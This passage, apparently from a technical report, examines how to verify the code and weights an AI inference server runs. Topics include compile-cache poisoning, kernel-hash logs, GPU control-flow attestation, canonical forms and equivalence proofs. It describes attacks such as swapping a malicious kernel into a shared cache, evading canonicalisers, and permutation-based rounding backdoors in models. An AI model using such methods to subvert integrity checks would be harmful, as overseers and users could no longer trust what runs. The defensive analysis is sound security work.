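The build system then becomes an attractive target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which the tools for building protected programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have substituted malware. The strongest safeguard they propose is a fully reproducible build, in which one party publishes the compiled program and the others compile the same source and compare the results. They also warn that attackers may reinstall an old version of the loader with a known flaw. Old kernels pose the same risk, because a signature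 stays valid after someone finds a bug in the signed code. To reject them, the loader would need a list of withdrawn kernels or a minimum version number.

Anthropic designed the system for confidentiality. If the loader runs correctly, the data should stay secret no matter what the rest of the system does. The answer could still be wrong, because the untrusted server decides which signed programs to call. If the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a kernel are both validly signed, the server could call the 8-bit one for a customer who paid for 16-bit precision. Anthropic calls the work an early sketch and, for now, relies on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators are not yet well established.

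### When the compiler reads a file that nobody measured

Measuring the compiler and its inputs is less restrictive, because the server can go on compiling whenever it likes. If a verifier knows the compiler C, the source code s and the settings g, and trusts C, then the kernel C(s, g) needs no separate check. But a server with a compile cache follows a different rule:

k = H(s, g, software versions, GPU type)

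kernel = cache[k] if that entry exists, and C(s, g) otherwise

The measurements determine the cache key k and the compiler's output C(s, g), but not the contents of the stored file, cache[k]. If that file exists, the server runs it without calling the compiler.

Suppose two servers share a compile cache on network storage outside the trusted execution environment. Server A boots an approved image and, because the cache is empty, compiles a kernel that merges an activation function with the quantisation step after it. It saves the kernel under the key 3f9c, in a file whose own hash is 81d0 (real hashes are much longer). Later, an insider who can write to the storage replaces the file with one whose hash is c27a. The new kernel does the same arithmetic, except that it corrupts the result when a particular pattern appears in its input. The insider built it for the same GPU, with the same versions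 of PyTorch and Triton.

In the afternoon, server B boots the same approved image. Its measurements match the reference values, so the key-release authority sends it the key to the weights. Server B hashes its unaltered source code and settings, gets 3f9c and finds an entry for it. The software versions and GPU type match, so server B loads the malicious kernel. Its attestation report contains the same software measurements as server A's.

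The simplest remedy is to start with an empty cache every time, but then the whole model has to be recompiled at every restart, which AWS Neuron introduced its cache partly to avoid. Another is to have server A sign the pair (3f9c, 81d0) with a key that only attested servers hold. Server B would load the file into protected memory, where the insider can't swap it, then hash it and check the signature before using it. The signature has to cover the pair, because otherwise the insider could move a genuine file to the wrong cache key. This protects the stored file, but it doesn't help if an attacker had already compromised server A when it compiled the kernel.

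An autotuner's saved results can cause a milder version of the same failure. If the file records only which candidate was fastest, an attacker who edits it can make the server choose a slow kernel or one that rounds differently, but every candidate still comes from the measured compiler. If the file contains values that the compiler writes into the code, a bad value might produce a faulty kernel. The operator has to find every such file, and PyTorch alone has separate caches for three components of its compiler.

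Juraj Bednar found a cache of this kind in a commercial service in August 2026 (*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, 2026). The service, Venice, sells access to AI models and offers an encrypted tier. In this tier, the user's software encrypts each prompt to a key in the attestation of a gateway, which the company Phala runs inside a trusted execution environment. The gateway decrypts the prompt, checks the attestation of an inference router and forwards the prompt to the router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU.

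Bednar, who develops client software for the service, reports that the gateway builds its code at boot using a persistent cache, instead of running a fixed program that the attestation covers, so the gateway's measurements don't establish exactly what code it runs. The user also depends on that code to check the router. Bednar found that on Venice's route the gateway records the result of this check but doesn't block the request if the check fails. The operator may also have injected an SSH key that gives root access to the gateway, and a user can't tell from the attestation whether this has happened. The measured claims don't cover the serving software or the weights.

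These are gaps in the evidence, and Bednar does not report any tampering. He still considers the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs. He cites a project by Andrew Miller that tests about twenty such providers daily. In its report on Venice, the project also found that attestation covers only parts of the system.

### What a log of kernels adds

A log of kernel hashes would have exposed the swap in the example, because server B would have logged c27a where server A logged 81d0. This works whether a kernel comes from the compiler, a cache or a colleague's laptop, as long as the server hashes the bytes it is about to run. The server should log the hash and fold it into one of the hardware's runtime registers before the kernel starts.

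A log can record each new kernel's SHA-256 hash in 32 bytes, but the verifier still has to decide whether an unfamiliar hash is acceptable. If the log also lists the compiler's inputs, the verifier can compile the kernel again and compare hashes. This works only if the compiler produces the same bytes each time and the log includes the autotuner's choices, which may differ between runs. If compilation isn't repeatable, the verifier needs either a canonical form that gives equivalent kernels the same hash or a proof that the new kernel is equivalent to an approved one.

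### Operating-system kernels that patch themselves

Linux has a smaller version of the same problem because it changes its own code in memory while it runs. In *Code Validation for Modern OS Kernels*, Kittel, Vogl and colleagues (2014) built a checker that derives what each permitted patch should look like and uses this to distinguish legitimate changes from malicious ones.

Some patches adapt the code to the hardware. When a machine has more than one active processor core, for example, Linux activates locks that stop the cores from interfering with one another. Other patches switch rarely used features on and off. To avoid testing a condition repeatedly, Linux overwrites the test with either an instruction that does nothing or a jump to the feature's code. A section of code with 30 independent switches has more than a billion valid versions, so a list of approved hashes isn't practical.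 Earlier protection systems blocked all changes to the code, including Linux's legitimate ones.

The checker runs outside the virtual machine it examines. It reads the processor's page tables to find all the operating-system kernel's executable memory. It loads a trusted copy of the code from separate storage and makes the changes that Linux would make while loading it, then compares the running code with this copy byte by byte. Wherever they differ, it looks for a permitted patch at that location and uses the current state of the machine to calculate the correct bytes. For a switch, the running code, Linux's record of the setting and the jump destination in the trusted copy must all be consistent.

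Kittel and colleagues tested the checker on four rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating-system kernel. It detected all four, including one that they had renamed after a legitimate module, and raised no false alarms over Linux's own patches. The first full check took about 4 seconds. Later checks of all 141 pages of executable code took 0.28 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per page.

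The method was tested on only four rootkits, and it has limits that more testing wouldn't remove. It gets some of its information about the machine's state from the system it is checking. For example, Linux uses code switches to turn some network filtering functions on and off, so an attacker who disabled a filter and updated Linux's record to match would leave code that looks valid. Kittel and colleagues acknowledge that a change can be consistent and still leave the system in a malicious state. A checker that scans at intervals can also miss a change that an attacker makes and reverses between scans. Proskurin (2025), of BlueRock Security, presented a system that instead works from outside Linux to prevent unauthorised changes to its code and mediate its patching.

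A verifier could apply the same principle to an AI server by recomputing each permitted change from trusted inputs. It would have more to recompute than with a Linux patch, which replaces a few bytes at a known place with one of a few known values, because torch.compile writes whole new kernels. The verifier would have to run the compiler again, and any part of the compiler that behaves unpredictably would cause false alarms.

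### Following the program as it runs

Even a complete log of approved kernels misses attacks that leave the code unchanged. If a kernel has a memory bug, a crafted input can overwrite a return address, which determines where execution continues when a function ends. The attacker can then run pieces of approved code in an order its programmers never intended. *Counteracting Data-Only Malware with Code Pointer Examination* (Kittel, Kirsch and Eckert, 2015) describes a way to search the operating-system kernel's memory for pointers that an attacker has set up for this purpose, with an overhead of less than 1 per cent.

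Control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes as it runs. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes a process in which the verifier sends a fresh challenge and a trusted component on the machine logs the running program's jumps. The component then authenticates the log together with the challenge and the program's code. The verifier compares the log with a control-flow graph, a map of every jump the program may legitimately make.

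WarpGuard, developed mostly by NVIDIA researchers, extends this method to GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each one would produce an unmanageable amount of data. The threads run in groups of up to 32, called warps, that carry out the same instruction together, so one thread can write a single 16-byte record for the whole warp. If the threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the threads on each branch in turn, and one thread from each branch writes a record.

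WarpGuard also records every kernel launch, including the kernel's hash, the number and grouping of threads, and the place in the CPU program that requested the launch. The verifier should check that the kernel is allowed at that place, because an approved kernel can still be the wrong one. In an example from Lindenmeier and colleagues, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another of the robot's legitimate models, which reports no obstacle for most inputs. A list of approved hashes would not reveal the swap. Checking the place of launch could also catch a server that used an approved 8-bit kernel where it should have used a 16-bit one.

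The researchers tested WarpGuard with a published attack in which a buffer overflow redirects a kernel to a function that adds 10, instead of 1, to a buffer. Both functions belonged to the approved kernel, so the log contained no unknown addresses. The verifier detected the attack because the kernel's control-flow graph did not allow the jump from one function to the other. The paper argues that WarpGuard would also detect altered kernels, substituted kernels and altered launch settings, but it reports no experiments on these attacks. The prototype prints the launch records for a person to inspect and collects the CPU's records without checking them.

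On a small Nvidia board for robots and other embedded devices, eight TensorRT models ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard recorded every basic block, a stretch of instructions with no jumps inside it. They ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded only function entries. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which may be true for a robot, but if even the 1.9-fold slowdown carried over to a data centre, the operator would need nearly twice as many GPUs. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Some CPUs can trace jumps in hardware with less than 5 per cent overhead, but Nvidia GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

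WarpGuard also relies on the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's runtime software being trustworthy, so it cannot defend against a malicious host operator. A subverted kernel might erase records from GPU memory before the CPU collects them. The prototype hashes kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function that was not designed to stop an attacker from creating two kernels with the same hash. The paper says in one place that the hash covers all instruction bytes, but describes the implementation as hashing only each instruction's position and opcode, the part that names the operation. If the implementation omits the rest of the instruction, an attacker could change a constant from 0.5 to 0.6 without affecting the hash. A production version would need a cryptographic hash of the complete kernel.

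Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude kernels that a compiler generates at runtime, since the verifier needs their control-flow graphs in advance. Launch records would be easier than jump records to extend to such kernels, because a verifier who can reproduce the compilation could compute the expected hash afterwards, without tracing every jump on the GPU.

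## Can a canonical form give all legitimate variants one hash?

A verifier could convert every program to a canonical form, an agreed representation that leaves out incidental differences, and hash the result. If the form were perfect, all legitimate variants would have the same hash. The verifier would then need only one reference value for them, instead of having to judge each unfamiliar hash in a log of kernels separately.

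A canonicaliser c converts a program p to its canonical form, c(p). In *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024) define two compiled Java files as equivalent if a chosen transformation, acting as c, gives the same output for both. Google, Oracle and others rebuild open-source Java software on secure machines, and the rebuilt files often differ from the originals. Engineers can chain several simple transformations and publish a hash of the final output.

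### Soundness, coverage and binding

A verifier can rely on a canonicaliser c only if it meets three requirements. Soundness means that if c(p) = c(q), then programs p and q are equivalent in a sense the verifier has stated in advance, such as bitwise equality or equality over the reals. Coverage means that if p and q are legitimate variants of each other, then c(p) = c(q). Binding means that the program that runs is the one whose canonical form the verifier checked.

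Soundness and coverage are each easy to satisfy alone. A canonicaliser that changes nothing is sound, but it covers only identical files, so it is no better than a fixed hash. One that turns every program into an empty file covers every legitimate variant, but it also accepts all malware. Binding depends on the system around the canonicaliser, so the canonicaliser alone can't guarantee it.

A canonical form can't express a numerical tolerance. Equality of forms is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Dietrich and colleagues point out that "similar enough" is not transitive. If the tolerance is 1, then 0 matches 0.9 and 0.9 matches 1.8, but 0 does not match 1.8. Rounding before hashing doesn't help, because 0.499 and 0.501 are very close but round to different whole numbers.

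### What can be normalised at each level

An archive may contain timestamps and list its files in whatever order the packing tool found them. A canonicaliser can set the timestamps to a fixed value and sort the files. Tinfoil's Modelwrap packs weights reproducibly for a similar reason.

In *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) tested this approach on 12,283 Java files that didn't match the published versions when rebuilt from source. Google's OSS-Rebuild tool made 9.48 per cent of them match, and a version with more rules raised this to 26.89 per cent. The researchers also warn that careless canonicalisation may remove meaningful differences, so a higher match rate is not always an improvement.

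Tensor layout allows more variation. Memory is a single long sequence, so software must choose an order for the numbers in a tensor's grid. The matrix with rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 can be stored row by row as 1 2 3 4 5 6, or column by column as 1 4 2 5 3 6. A tensor's strides are the distances in memory between neighbouring entries along each axis. A library may also add padding, which is unused space that makes each row start at a convenient address. A canonicaliser can read the entries by their position in the grid and write them out in a fixed order without padding. This only moves numbers, so it doesn't round them.

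The canonicaliser has to track the positions of the entries as well as the tensor's shape. Transposing the matrix above gives rows 1 4, 2 5 and 3 6. Reshaping it, which cuts the same row of numbers in different places, gives 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6. Both results are 3 by 2. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug of this kind in Amazon's serving software, where a wrong reshape could corrupt the model's output without an error message. Their tool, Scalify, gives each axis a symbol to catch such mistakes. A tensor of shape (4, 64, 4096) becomes (i, j, k), and merging its first two axes gives (i⊗j, k). Merging them in the opposite order gives (j⊗i, k), which has the same shape, (256, 4096), but a different symbolic form.

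At the graph level, compilers may rename operations or list them in another order. A canonicaliser can remove both differences by computing a hash for each node from what it does:

h(node) = H(operation, settings, h(input 1), h(input 2), …)

The hashing starts from the weights and the model's inputs and ends at its outputs. The final hash does not depend on names, listing order, or nodes that contribute nothing to an output. For addition, where the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, the canonicaliser can sort their hashes first. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts a model's operations into a canonical order before committing to the graph with a hash.

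The machine code of two builds of one kernel may use different addresses and registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation. A canonicaliser can replace each address with a label for its target and number the registers in order of first use. *DALEQ* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2025) does something similar for Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. The tool gives jump targets standard labels, drops line numbers and unused labels, and sets the bytecode version number to zero.

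Dietrich and colleagues compared 14,156 pairs of Java archives that different organisations had built from equivalent source code. In 26.49 per cent of the pairs, at least one compiled file differed. Their equivalence tests reduced this to 13.65 per cent at best, so about half of the mismatches remained. Many of the differences were trivial. In just over half of the differing compiled files, the table of constants held the same entries in another order. GPU compilers also reorder instructions and unroll loops, so a canonicaliser for GPU machine code would probably cover a smaller share of honest variants than these tests did.

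### Rewriting to a normal form

The canonicaliser also needs rewrite rules, because removing names and padding doesn't make a folded constant match the calculation that produced it. Each rule replaces one pattern with another, such as y/1 with y. The canonicaliser applies its rules until none matches, and the result is called a normal form.

Chen and colleagues' two-operator model, which a compiler reduced to 0.1x + 0.2, shows how this works:

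((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0

→ ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/1 (compute the root)

→ (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 (remove the division by 1)

→ 0.1x + (0.3 − 0.1) (regroup)

→ 0.1x + 0.2 (fold the constants)

The compiled program is already in the final form, so both versions get the same hash. This is the right result if the verifier has chosen to define equality over the real numbers.

That result is wrong for bitwise equality because of the regrouping step. Suppose x = 50,000,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, with rounding after every operation. Then 0.1x is 5,000,000, and the representable numbers nearby are 0.5 apart. The original program adds 0.3, which rounds up to 5,000,000.5, then subtracts 0.1, which rounds back to the same number. The compiled program adds 0.2, which rounds down to 5,000,000. The rules applied before regrouping are exact, since √1 is 1 and dividing by 1 changes nothing. A canonicaliser limited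 to exact rules would therefore stop at (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 and give the two programs different hashes. It would be sound for bitwise equality but would reject an ordinary compiler optimisation.

The canonicaliser also needs a rule for how to do the folding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 is about 0.20000002 instead of 0.2, because neither 0.3 nor 0.1 can be stored exactly. That result is one step above the 32-bit number nearest to 0.2, so two honest canonicalisers that fold in different formats would produce different hashes for the same program.

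Rewriting gives each program exactly one normal form if the rules terminate and are confluent. Termination means rewriting always stops. A rule that turns a + b into b + a never terminates, because it can be applied to its own result forever. The usual fix is to allow the swap only when it brings the expression closer to a fixed order, for example by moving constants to the right.

Confluence means that whenever rules can take a program to two different results, further rewriting can bring those results back together. Suppose that a canonicaliser has these two rules:

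x + x → 2x

(a + b) + c → a + (b + c)

Applying the doubling rule to (x + x) + y gives 2x + y, while applying the regrouping rule gives x + (x + y). Neither rule applies to either result, so one program has two normal forms and potentially two hashes. A third rule, x + (x + y) → 2x + y, fixes this case, but the designer then has to check how it interacts with all the other rules.

### What MLIR's canonicalisation pass promises

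Compilers already contain canonicalisation passes, so one option is to hash their output. MLIR is a widely used framework for building compilers, including compilers for AI models. Its documentation page *Operation Canonicalization* describes one pass that all its intermediate representations share. The pass removes operations that have no side effects and whose results nobody uses, folds constants, and moves constants to the right of operators such as addition. Each kind of representation can add its own rules.

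According to this page, the pass is "best-effort" and MLIR has no formally defined canonical form. The pass applies rules greedily until nothing changes or it reaches an iteration or rewrite limit. The project expects developers to write rules that converge and treats a cycle of rewrites as a bug, but nobody proves that the whole collection is confluent. Some rules don't apply where they would create very large constants. The resulting form keeps changing as contributors add and remove rules.

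MLIR's developers designed the pass to make later optimisation easier, and these limits do little harm for that purpose. They advise that a compiler should still work correctly without the pass. For a verifier, the limits mean that two legitimate variants may get different hashes, and that upgrading MLIR may change every reference value. Fixing the version and settings would prevent the changes caused by upgrades, but legitimate variants could still get different hashes.

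### Keeping every form in an e-graph

The trouble with (x + x) + y arose because each rewrite replaced the previous form. An e-graph is a data structure that keeps every form. *HEC* (2025) explains that it groups expressions into e-classes, which are sets of expressions known to be equivalent. If x + x and 2x are in the same e-class, then (x + x) + y and 2x + y automatically share one too, because they apply the same operation to equivalent inputs. The regrouped form x + (x + y) joins the class containing (x + x) + y without replacing anything, so the order of the rules no longer matters.

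Equality saturation means applying all the rules until they add nothing new. To compare two programs, a tool puts both into one e-graph, saturates it, and checks whether their outputs are in the same e-class.

Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, used an e-graph to compare two implementations of the same models, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM. In GPT-2, an older language model, the two store some weight matrices in transposed layouts and multiply by them with different operations. Their tool, Emerge, first runs both versions and compares the loaded weights, which reveals the transposition. It then looks for other intermediate results with matching values and proposes a rule to explain each match. For GPT-2, it found that

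linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

where both sides multiply a by c and add b. If the rule passes a check, Emerge merges the two nodes and carries the result forward through the graph. It matched the two implementations of all five model families tested, taking between 11 and 350 seconds for each.

Scalify handles larger models. It took 2 minutes 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer to compare a single-device version of Llama-3.1-405B with one split across 32 processor cores. Zulkifli and colleagues cut the graph at layer boundaries and reused their results for layers with the same structure. Without the cuts, the tool ran out of resources on a model with only 8 billion parameters. However, because of the cuts, Scalify can miss a legitimate rewrite that crosses a boundary and then fail to verify a correct graph.

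Both tools compare two graphs, so they don't produce a canonical hash. In principle, a verifier could choose the smallest expression from the output's e-class, break ties by a fixed rule, and hash that. But two variants would reliably give the same expression only if saturation finished for both, and large graphs can exhaust the available memory first. Zhan and colleagues limited Emerge to two rounds. Comparing each new graph with an approved one is more practical. If the tool finds them equivalent, the verifier can add the new graph's ordinary hash to the list of reference values, so the compute-intensive comparison happens only once per variant.

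### Why no canonical form is complete

No canonicaliser can have perfect soundness and coverage for arbitrary programs. Suppose a canonicaliser c did. Take any program Q that prints nothing. Let A be a program that runs Q and then prints 1, and let B be a program that prints 1 immediately. A and B behave alike if and only if Q eventually finishes. We could therefore determine whether any given program finishes by comparing c(A) with c(B), but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that a practical method should accept only programs it can show to be equivalent, even though it will reject some equivalent programs.

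Model graphs are easier to handle because they are written in a more restricted language. A graph of fixed size without loops always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle compare two such graphs on every input. However, 100 numbers of 16 bits each already allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations. For graphs that only add and multiply, multiplying out all the brackets, collecting like terms and sorting them gives a complete canonical form over the reals. This may still take too much computation, because a product of n brackets with two different variables in each expands to 2ⁿ terms.

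Real models also contain exponentials, square roots and choices that depend on the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the input determines which parts of the network process each token. Emerge covers only the paths that its test inputs take. Tools for real models therefore work with narrower classes of change. Scalify reports that many production frameworks reshape tensors by merging or splitting axes, so its layout analysis handles those reshapes but not arbitrary ones.

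### How an attacker could exploit the form

An attacker who knows the canonicaliser will look for a malicious program with an approved canonical form, or for a way to make the verifier check a harmless program while a different one runs. There are five main types of loophole.

The simplest case is a field that the canonicaliser ignores. An attacker can change that field freely, which is safe only if no software that affects the result ever reads it. If the canonicaliser drops the padding in a weight tensor but a faulty kernel reads past the end of each row, the padding becomes an unchecked input to the calculation. Node names are safe to ignore unless a later compiler pass uses them to choose kernels. Dietrich and Hassanshahi label each set of rules in their tool as sound or "soundy". A soundy rule may treat two programs as equivalent even though they can behave differently, but only if the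 application uses reflection (Java's facility for inspecting its own code) or a related feature. Users who need strict soundness can remove the soundy rules.

Even if the canonicaliser keeps every field, the serving stack may interpret the file differently. XML signature wrapping is the classic precedent. An XML signature can cover only one element, which the verifier finds by its identifier. The attacker moves the signed element elsewhere in the document and puts a forged one in its original place. The signature check succeeds because the verifier finds the genuine element, but the application reads the element in the original place and acts on the forgery. XML's standard canonical form doesn't prevent this, because the verifier and the application read different elements.

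Two AI programs can run different calculations from the same model and configuration, even without an attacker. Zhan and colleagues found that Transformers applied a setting in the OLMoE model that limits the size of certain values used in attention, but vLLM ignored it. A verifier who canonicalised the configuration with Transformers and served the model with vLLM would therefore have checked a different calculation from the one that ran.

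Unsound rewrite rules give different programs the same canonical form. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that is correct for a list of numbers but wrong for a table. One side of the rule keeps the first half of the entries along each axis, and the other side keeps every second entry. Both sides then set to zero every entry whose position, counting from 0, is at least 1 along all axes. In a list, only the first entry survives, so both sides agree. In a table, the whole first row and first column survive, and these differ between the two sides. Tests on lists alone would miss the error.

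Removing unused code is also unsound if the code has side effects. An operation whose result is never used might still overwrite the attention cache or send data over the network. MLIR therefore removes an unused operation only if it is declared to have no side effects, but a wrong declaration would defeat this safeguard.

Random testing doesn't reliably find rules that an attacker has designed to fail. Of the 86 rule instances that Emerge derived for its five models, it proved 64 with a logic solver and only tested the other 22 on random inputs. The tested rules were mostly for fused operations, including attention, whose internal workings the solver couldn't analyse. If an attacker built a fused kernel that misbehaves only when 64 particular bits of its input match a secret pattern, a million random inputs would trigger it with a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. Zhan and colleagues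 report that none of the tested rules led to a wrong result in their experiments, but they compared implementations from ordinary developers, not kernels built to pass the test.

### One hash for two different answers

A canonicaliser can follow its rules correctly and still use the wrong notion of sameness. Consider two weight matrices that a model multiplies together, W1·W2. If P is a permutation, a matrix that only changes the order of entries, then over the reals

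W1·W2 = (W1·P)(P⁻¹·W2)

The right-hand side puts the columns of W1 in another order and the rows of W2 in the same new order, so every number still meets its original partner. Only the order of the sum changes. Here is a small case with one row and one column:

W1 = (100,000,000, 0.5, −100,000,000) and W2 = (1, 2, 1)

The three products are 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. If a computer adds them from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, it loses the 1 to rounding in the first addition and gets 0. Now let P swap the second and third positions:

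W1·P = (100,000,000, −100,000,000, 0.5) and P⁻¹·W2 = (1, 1, 2)

The two large products now cancel first, and the result is 1.

A canonicaliser for equality over the reals could sort the columns of W1 by a fixed rule and reorder the rows of W2 to match. Both versions would then have the same hash, although one computes 0 and the other computes 1. If the inner dimension has 4,096 entries, that hash covers 4,096! possible orders, a number with more than 13,000 digits. An attacker can search them for an order that produces useful rounding, and Möller and colleagues use such permutations as part of their hardware-triggered backdoors. If the verifier needs to detect differences in rounding, the canonical form has to preserve the order of the weights. The result also depends on the order in which the kernel adds the products, which the weights don't determine.

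Emerge has a related weakness if used for security. By default, it treats two values as matching if they agree within a tolerance of 10⁻², and it can merge weight tensors based on such a match alone. Many weights in a language model are only a few hundredths, so this default could accept noticeably altered weights. The tolerance makes sense for finding bugs, because rounding causes intermediate results to differ. It is unnecessary for stored weights, because a transposition moves numbers without changing them, so a verifier could require every bit to match.

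### Checking one program and running another

The last loophole is that the hash may not be bound to the code that runs. The poisoned compile cache in the previous section is one example. A canonical hash of the graph would not have exposed it, because the malicious kernel entered after the stage that the hash covered.

The check also doesn't cover code outside the captured graph. Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on 13 known bugs in the two libraries, and it missed three. Two were in branches that the test inputs didn't trigger, and the third was in the code that loads the weights, which runs outside the graph. An insider could put a malicious change in either place to avoid the check.

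Comparison tools may also rely on outside information. To compare a model on one device with a version split across many, Scalify needs a record of which part of each tensor went to which device. A modified compiler records most of this in annotations, and Scalify's developers specify the rest by hand. If an annotation were false, Scalify's proof might be valid but describe an arrangement of weights that the server doesn't use.

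### Compiling the canonical form itself

A stricter design closes several of these loopholes by running the canonical form c(p) instead of the submitted program p. A measured loader converts p to c(p) inside protected memory, hashes c(p) and compares the hash with the reference value. If they match, the loader passes the same bytes it hashed to the compiler.

If an attacker now submits a malicious program with the same form as an approved one, the server runs the approved form. Ignored fields can't affect the result, because the canonicaliser removes them before compilation. A second parser can't read the original file differently, because it never receives that file. Even an unsound rule doesn't help the attacker substitute a program, because the server compiles all programs with the same form from the same bytes. Such a rule might still turn a good model into a bad one, so whoever approves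 the reference value should test c(p) instead of the original.

In the permutation example, if the loader sorts the columns of W1 and the rows of W2 and keeps them in that order, the compiler receives identical weights for both versions of the model. With the same kernel, both versions then give the same answer. That answer depends on the sorting rule and may differ from the one the model's developer saw.

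This works only if the canonical form remains a complete, runnable program. The output of MLIR's canonicalisation pass qualifies because it is still a program in the intermediate representation, which the compiler continues compiling. DALEQ's output does not, because it is a textual description intended only for comparison. A form that records only hashes would fail for the same reason.

The design also leaves everything after the canonical form unchecked, including the choice of kernels, the compile cache and the driver's final translation. The model may contain a backdoor that appears only after compilation, as in Chen and colleagues' attack, and a loader that compiled the model correctly would still produce the backdoor. Performance may also suffer, because the compiler has to redo any optimisation that canonicalisation removed.

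The table below compares the methods on the three demands.

| Method | Soundness | Coverage | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original file | Bitwise equality of files | Identical files only | Strong if the system checks every read, but excludes code generated later |
| Canonical packaging | Good if nothing reads the removed fields | Timestamps and file order; 27% of mismatches in the Java test | Depends on what happens after unpacking |
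| Fixed tensor layout | Exact for the stored numbers, but not for later rounding | Strides, padding and known transpositions | Lost if unmeasured software rearranges the weights afterwards |
| Graph hash without names or order | Good if removed nodes have no side effects | Renamed, reordered and unused nodes | Covers the graph but not its kernels |
| Rewriting to a normal form | As good as the rules; only over the reals if they regroup sums | All variants the rules connect, if rewriting terminates and is confluent | Covers the graph but not its kernels |
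| Hash after MLIR's pass | Depends on the rules in use | Best-effort, and changes between versions | Better if the compiler continues from the hashed output |
| Comparison in an e-graph | As good as the rules, some of which may only have been tested | Wide, but misses some correct graphs and gives no single hash | Covers only the captured graph and the paths examined |
| Normalised machine code | Depends on which details the tool ignores | Addresses, labels and registers; at best about half of mismatched Java archives | Close to what runs, if the driver doesn't translate it again |
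| Compiling the canonical form | Unsound rules can't be used to substitute a program, but can damage the model | The same as the canonicaliser it uses | Strong up to the compiler; caches and the driver need separate checks |

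## Can an optimised kernel be proved equivalent to its reference?

When a log of kernels contains an unfamiliar hash, the verifier has to find out whether the new kernel does the same calculation as an approved one. The graph comparisons in the previous section can't show this, because they stop before the compiler writes any kernels. Testing isn't enough either, because a tampered kernel may differ from the approved one only on inputs that nobody tries. A mathematical proof of equivalence covers every input, and software can now produce such proofs automatically for some real GPU kernels, often within minutes.

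### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One approach is to prove once that a compiler is correct, or at least that its rules for rewriting programs are. The alternative is translation validation, which treats the compiler as untrusted. Each time the compiler runs, a separate tool tries to prove that the output program is equivalent to the input program. Lopes, Lee and colleagues describe such a tool, Alive2, for the widely used compiler framework LLVM in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*. Alive2 had found 50 bugs by the time they presented it.

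For tamper checking, translation validation has the advantage of examining the kernel itself, whoever wrote it. A proof about a compiler doesn't protect a server that loads a poisoned kernel from its cache, because the compiler never produced that kernel. But with translation validation, each new kernel needs its own check, and the tool may fail to find a proof even when the kernel is correct.

Translation validation can in principle be applied to code produced at runtime. *Translation Validation for JIT Compiler in the V8 JavaScript Engine* (Kwon, Kwon and colleagues) applies it to a just-in-time compiler for JavaScript. Some validators need help from the compiler. *Translation Validation of Tensor Programming Languages* (Clément, 2022) checks programs in the tensor language Halide using compiler annotations that link each piece of generated code to the part of the specification it computes.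 A verifier who suspects the compiler should accept such annotations only if a false one makes the proof fail.

### Proving rewrite rules for tensors of any size

TensorRight, a tool built by Arora and colleagues, proves rewrite rules correct for tensors with any number of axes and any length along each axis. The proof has to be this general to rule out faulty rules like the one in the previous section, which was correct for lists but wrong for tables.

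TensorRight represents each length by a symbol that can stand for any whole number, then passes the problem to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a logical formula true. If the solver shows that no values make the two sides of the rule differ, the rule is correct for all lengths. The number of axes is harder to handle, because a formula needs a fixed number of symbols. Arora and colleagues proved that every rule in their language has a limit k such that if the rule is correct for up to k axes, it is correct for any number of axes.

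The argument works by shrinking counterexamples. Suppose the faulty rule's two sides differ at position (0, 0, 1) of a three-dimensional block. Dropping either of the first two coordinates leaves (0, 1), a position in a table where the sides also differ. Any failure in three or more dimensions therefore also appears in two. It can't be shrunk to one dimension, because the sides agree everywhere in a list, so k is 2 for this rule.

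TensorRight calculates a safe value of k from the rule's text. For a rule that reads one input tensor at n different positions and contains m conditions,

k = n(n − 1)/2 + m, or 1 if that is larger.

Shrinking a counterexample must not change whether a condition is true, which may require keeping one axis per condition. It must also not merge two positions that hold different values, which may require keeping one axis per pair of positions. All other axes can be removed. If a rule treats some axes differently from others, TensorRight calculates a separate limit for each group of axes.

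The researchers tried this on all 175 rules in the algebraic simplifier of XLA, a compiler used by TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. They could express 121 of the rules in TensorRight's language and proved 115 of those. Each of 108 proofs took less than a second, and the slowest took 23 seconds. Some rules that rearrange long sums needed a hint from the user about which terms correspond, but the solver checks the hint, so a wrong one can't produce a false proof.

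The language can't express any of the 29 rules that depend on memory layout, such as those involving reshapes. This gap matters because a wrong reshape caused the bug in Amazon's serving software mentioned earlier. The proofs also apply to the rules as the researchers rewrote them, not to XLA's own code. If an insider changed that code, the proofs would still be valid but would no longer describe the compiler in use. A verifier who relies on the proofs therefore has to measure the compiler as well.

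### An early validator for machine-learning compilers

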